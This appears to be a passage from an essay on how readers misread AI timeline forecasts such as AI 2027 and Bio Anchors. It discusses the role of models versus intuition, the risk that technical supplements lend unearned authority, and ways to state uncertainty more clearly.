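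Readers also misunderstood what the models were for. One commenter had found that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the story. Kokotajlo thought this description understated the models' role, which varied. The forecast of computing power went straight into the story, and the takeoff model helped choose its milestones, while the timelines model was mainly a check. Readers of the finished website could not easily tell these uses apart, and the misleading graph, which did not come from the timelines model, made this harder.

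Someone who helped with the project wondered whether it would have been better to publish no supplements. He saw them as essays explaining some of the intuitions behind the story, and wanted people to argue with the story itself. His remark gives the laundering charge some support, since a reader who sees five technical supplements will naturally assume that the story rests on them. But without them, titotal could not have found the faults in the timelines model, and readers would still have seen the year in the title.

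All this evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. AI 2027 also had a vivid story and a publicity campaign, and one of its critics was more suspicious of the storytelling than of the equations.

### Helping readers judge a forecast

Giving a range is worthwhile because it reduces readers' trust only a little, but a forecaster who wants readers to notice how wide the range is should put it in a sentence. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder, from mid-2027 to 2085, spans almost six decades. Readers would be more likely to notice that width in the sentence "It could come next year or after most of today's programmers have retired" than in two dates in a table.

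Interactive inputs help readers who use them. In the cases here, a few committed people did so, such as Kokotajlo with Cotra's spreadsheet and the Reddit user with the AI 2027 simulation, and other readers benefited when they published what they found. Participants in the experiments on trust saw fixed text, so those experiments provide no evidence on whether a casual reader would learn anything from sliders. A casual user who changes one setting at a time can also draw the wrong lesson, as the copy of Bio Anchors showed.

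The most direct remedy for borrowed authority is to state the gap between a model and its author's belief, but this works only if readers see it. AI 2027 put the gap between its story and its authors' medians in a footnote, and described the size of the gap with the word "somewhat". It could have said under the title, "The story is set in 2027, and our medians run from 2028 to 2031." The experiments on trust suggest that figures like these keep readers' confidence better than a general warning does.

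Official statisticians have good reason to avoid vague caveats that make people doubt a sound figure, but a forecaster whose inputs are mostly intuition should want readers to doubt the result. Stating beside the headline date that most of the inputs are guesses might do this better than giving a range. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably not have objected to the effects of Cotra's estimate if Open Philanthropy had labelled it as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. Cotra did call her report a draft and ask people not to share its key charts by themselves, but people repeating her estimate could more easily leave out the word "draft" than the date.
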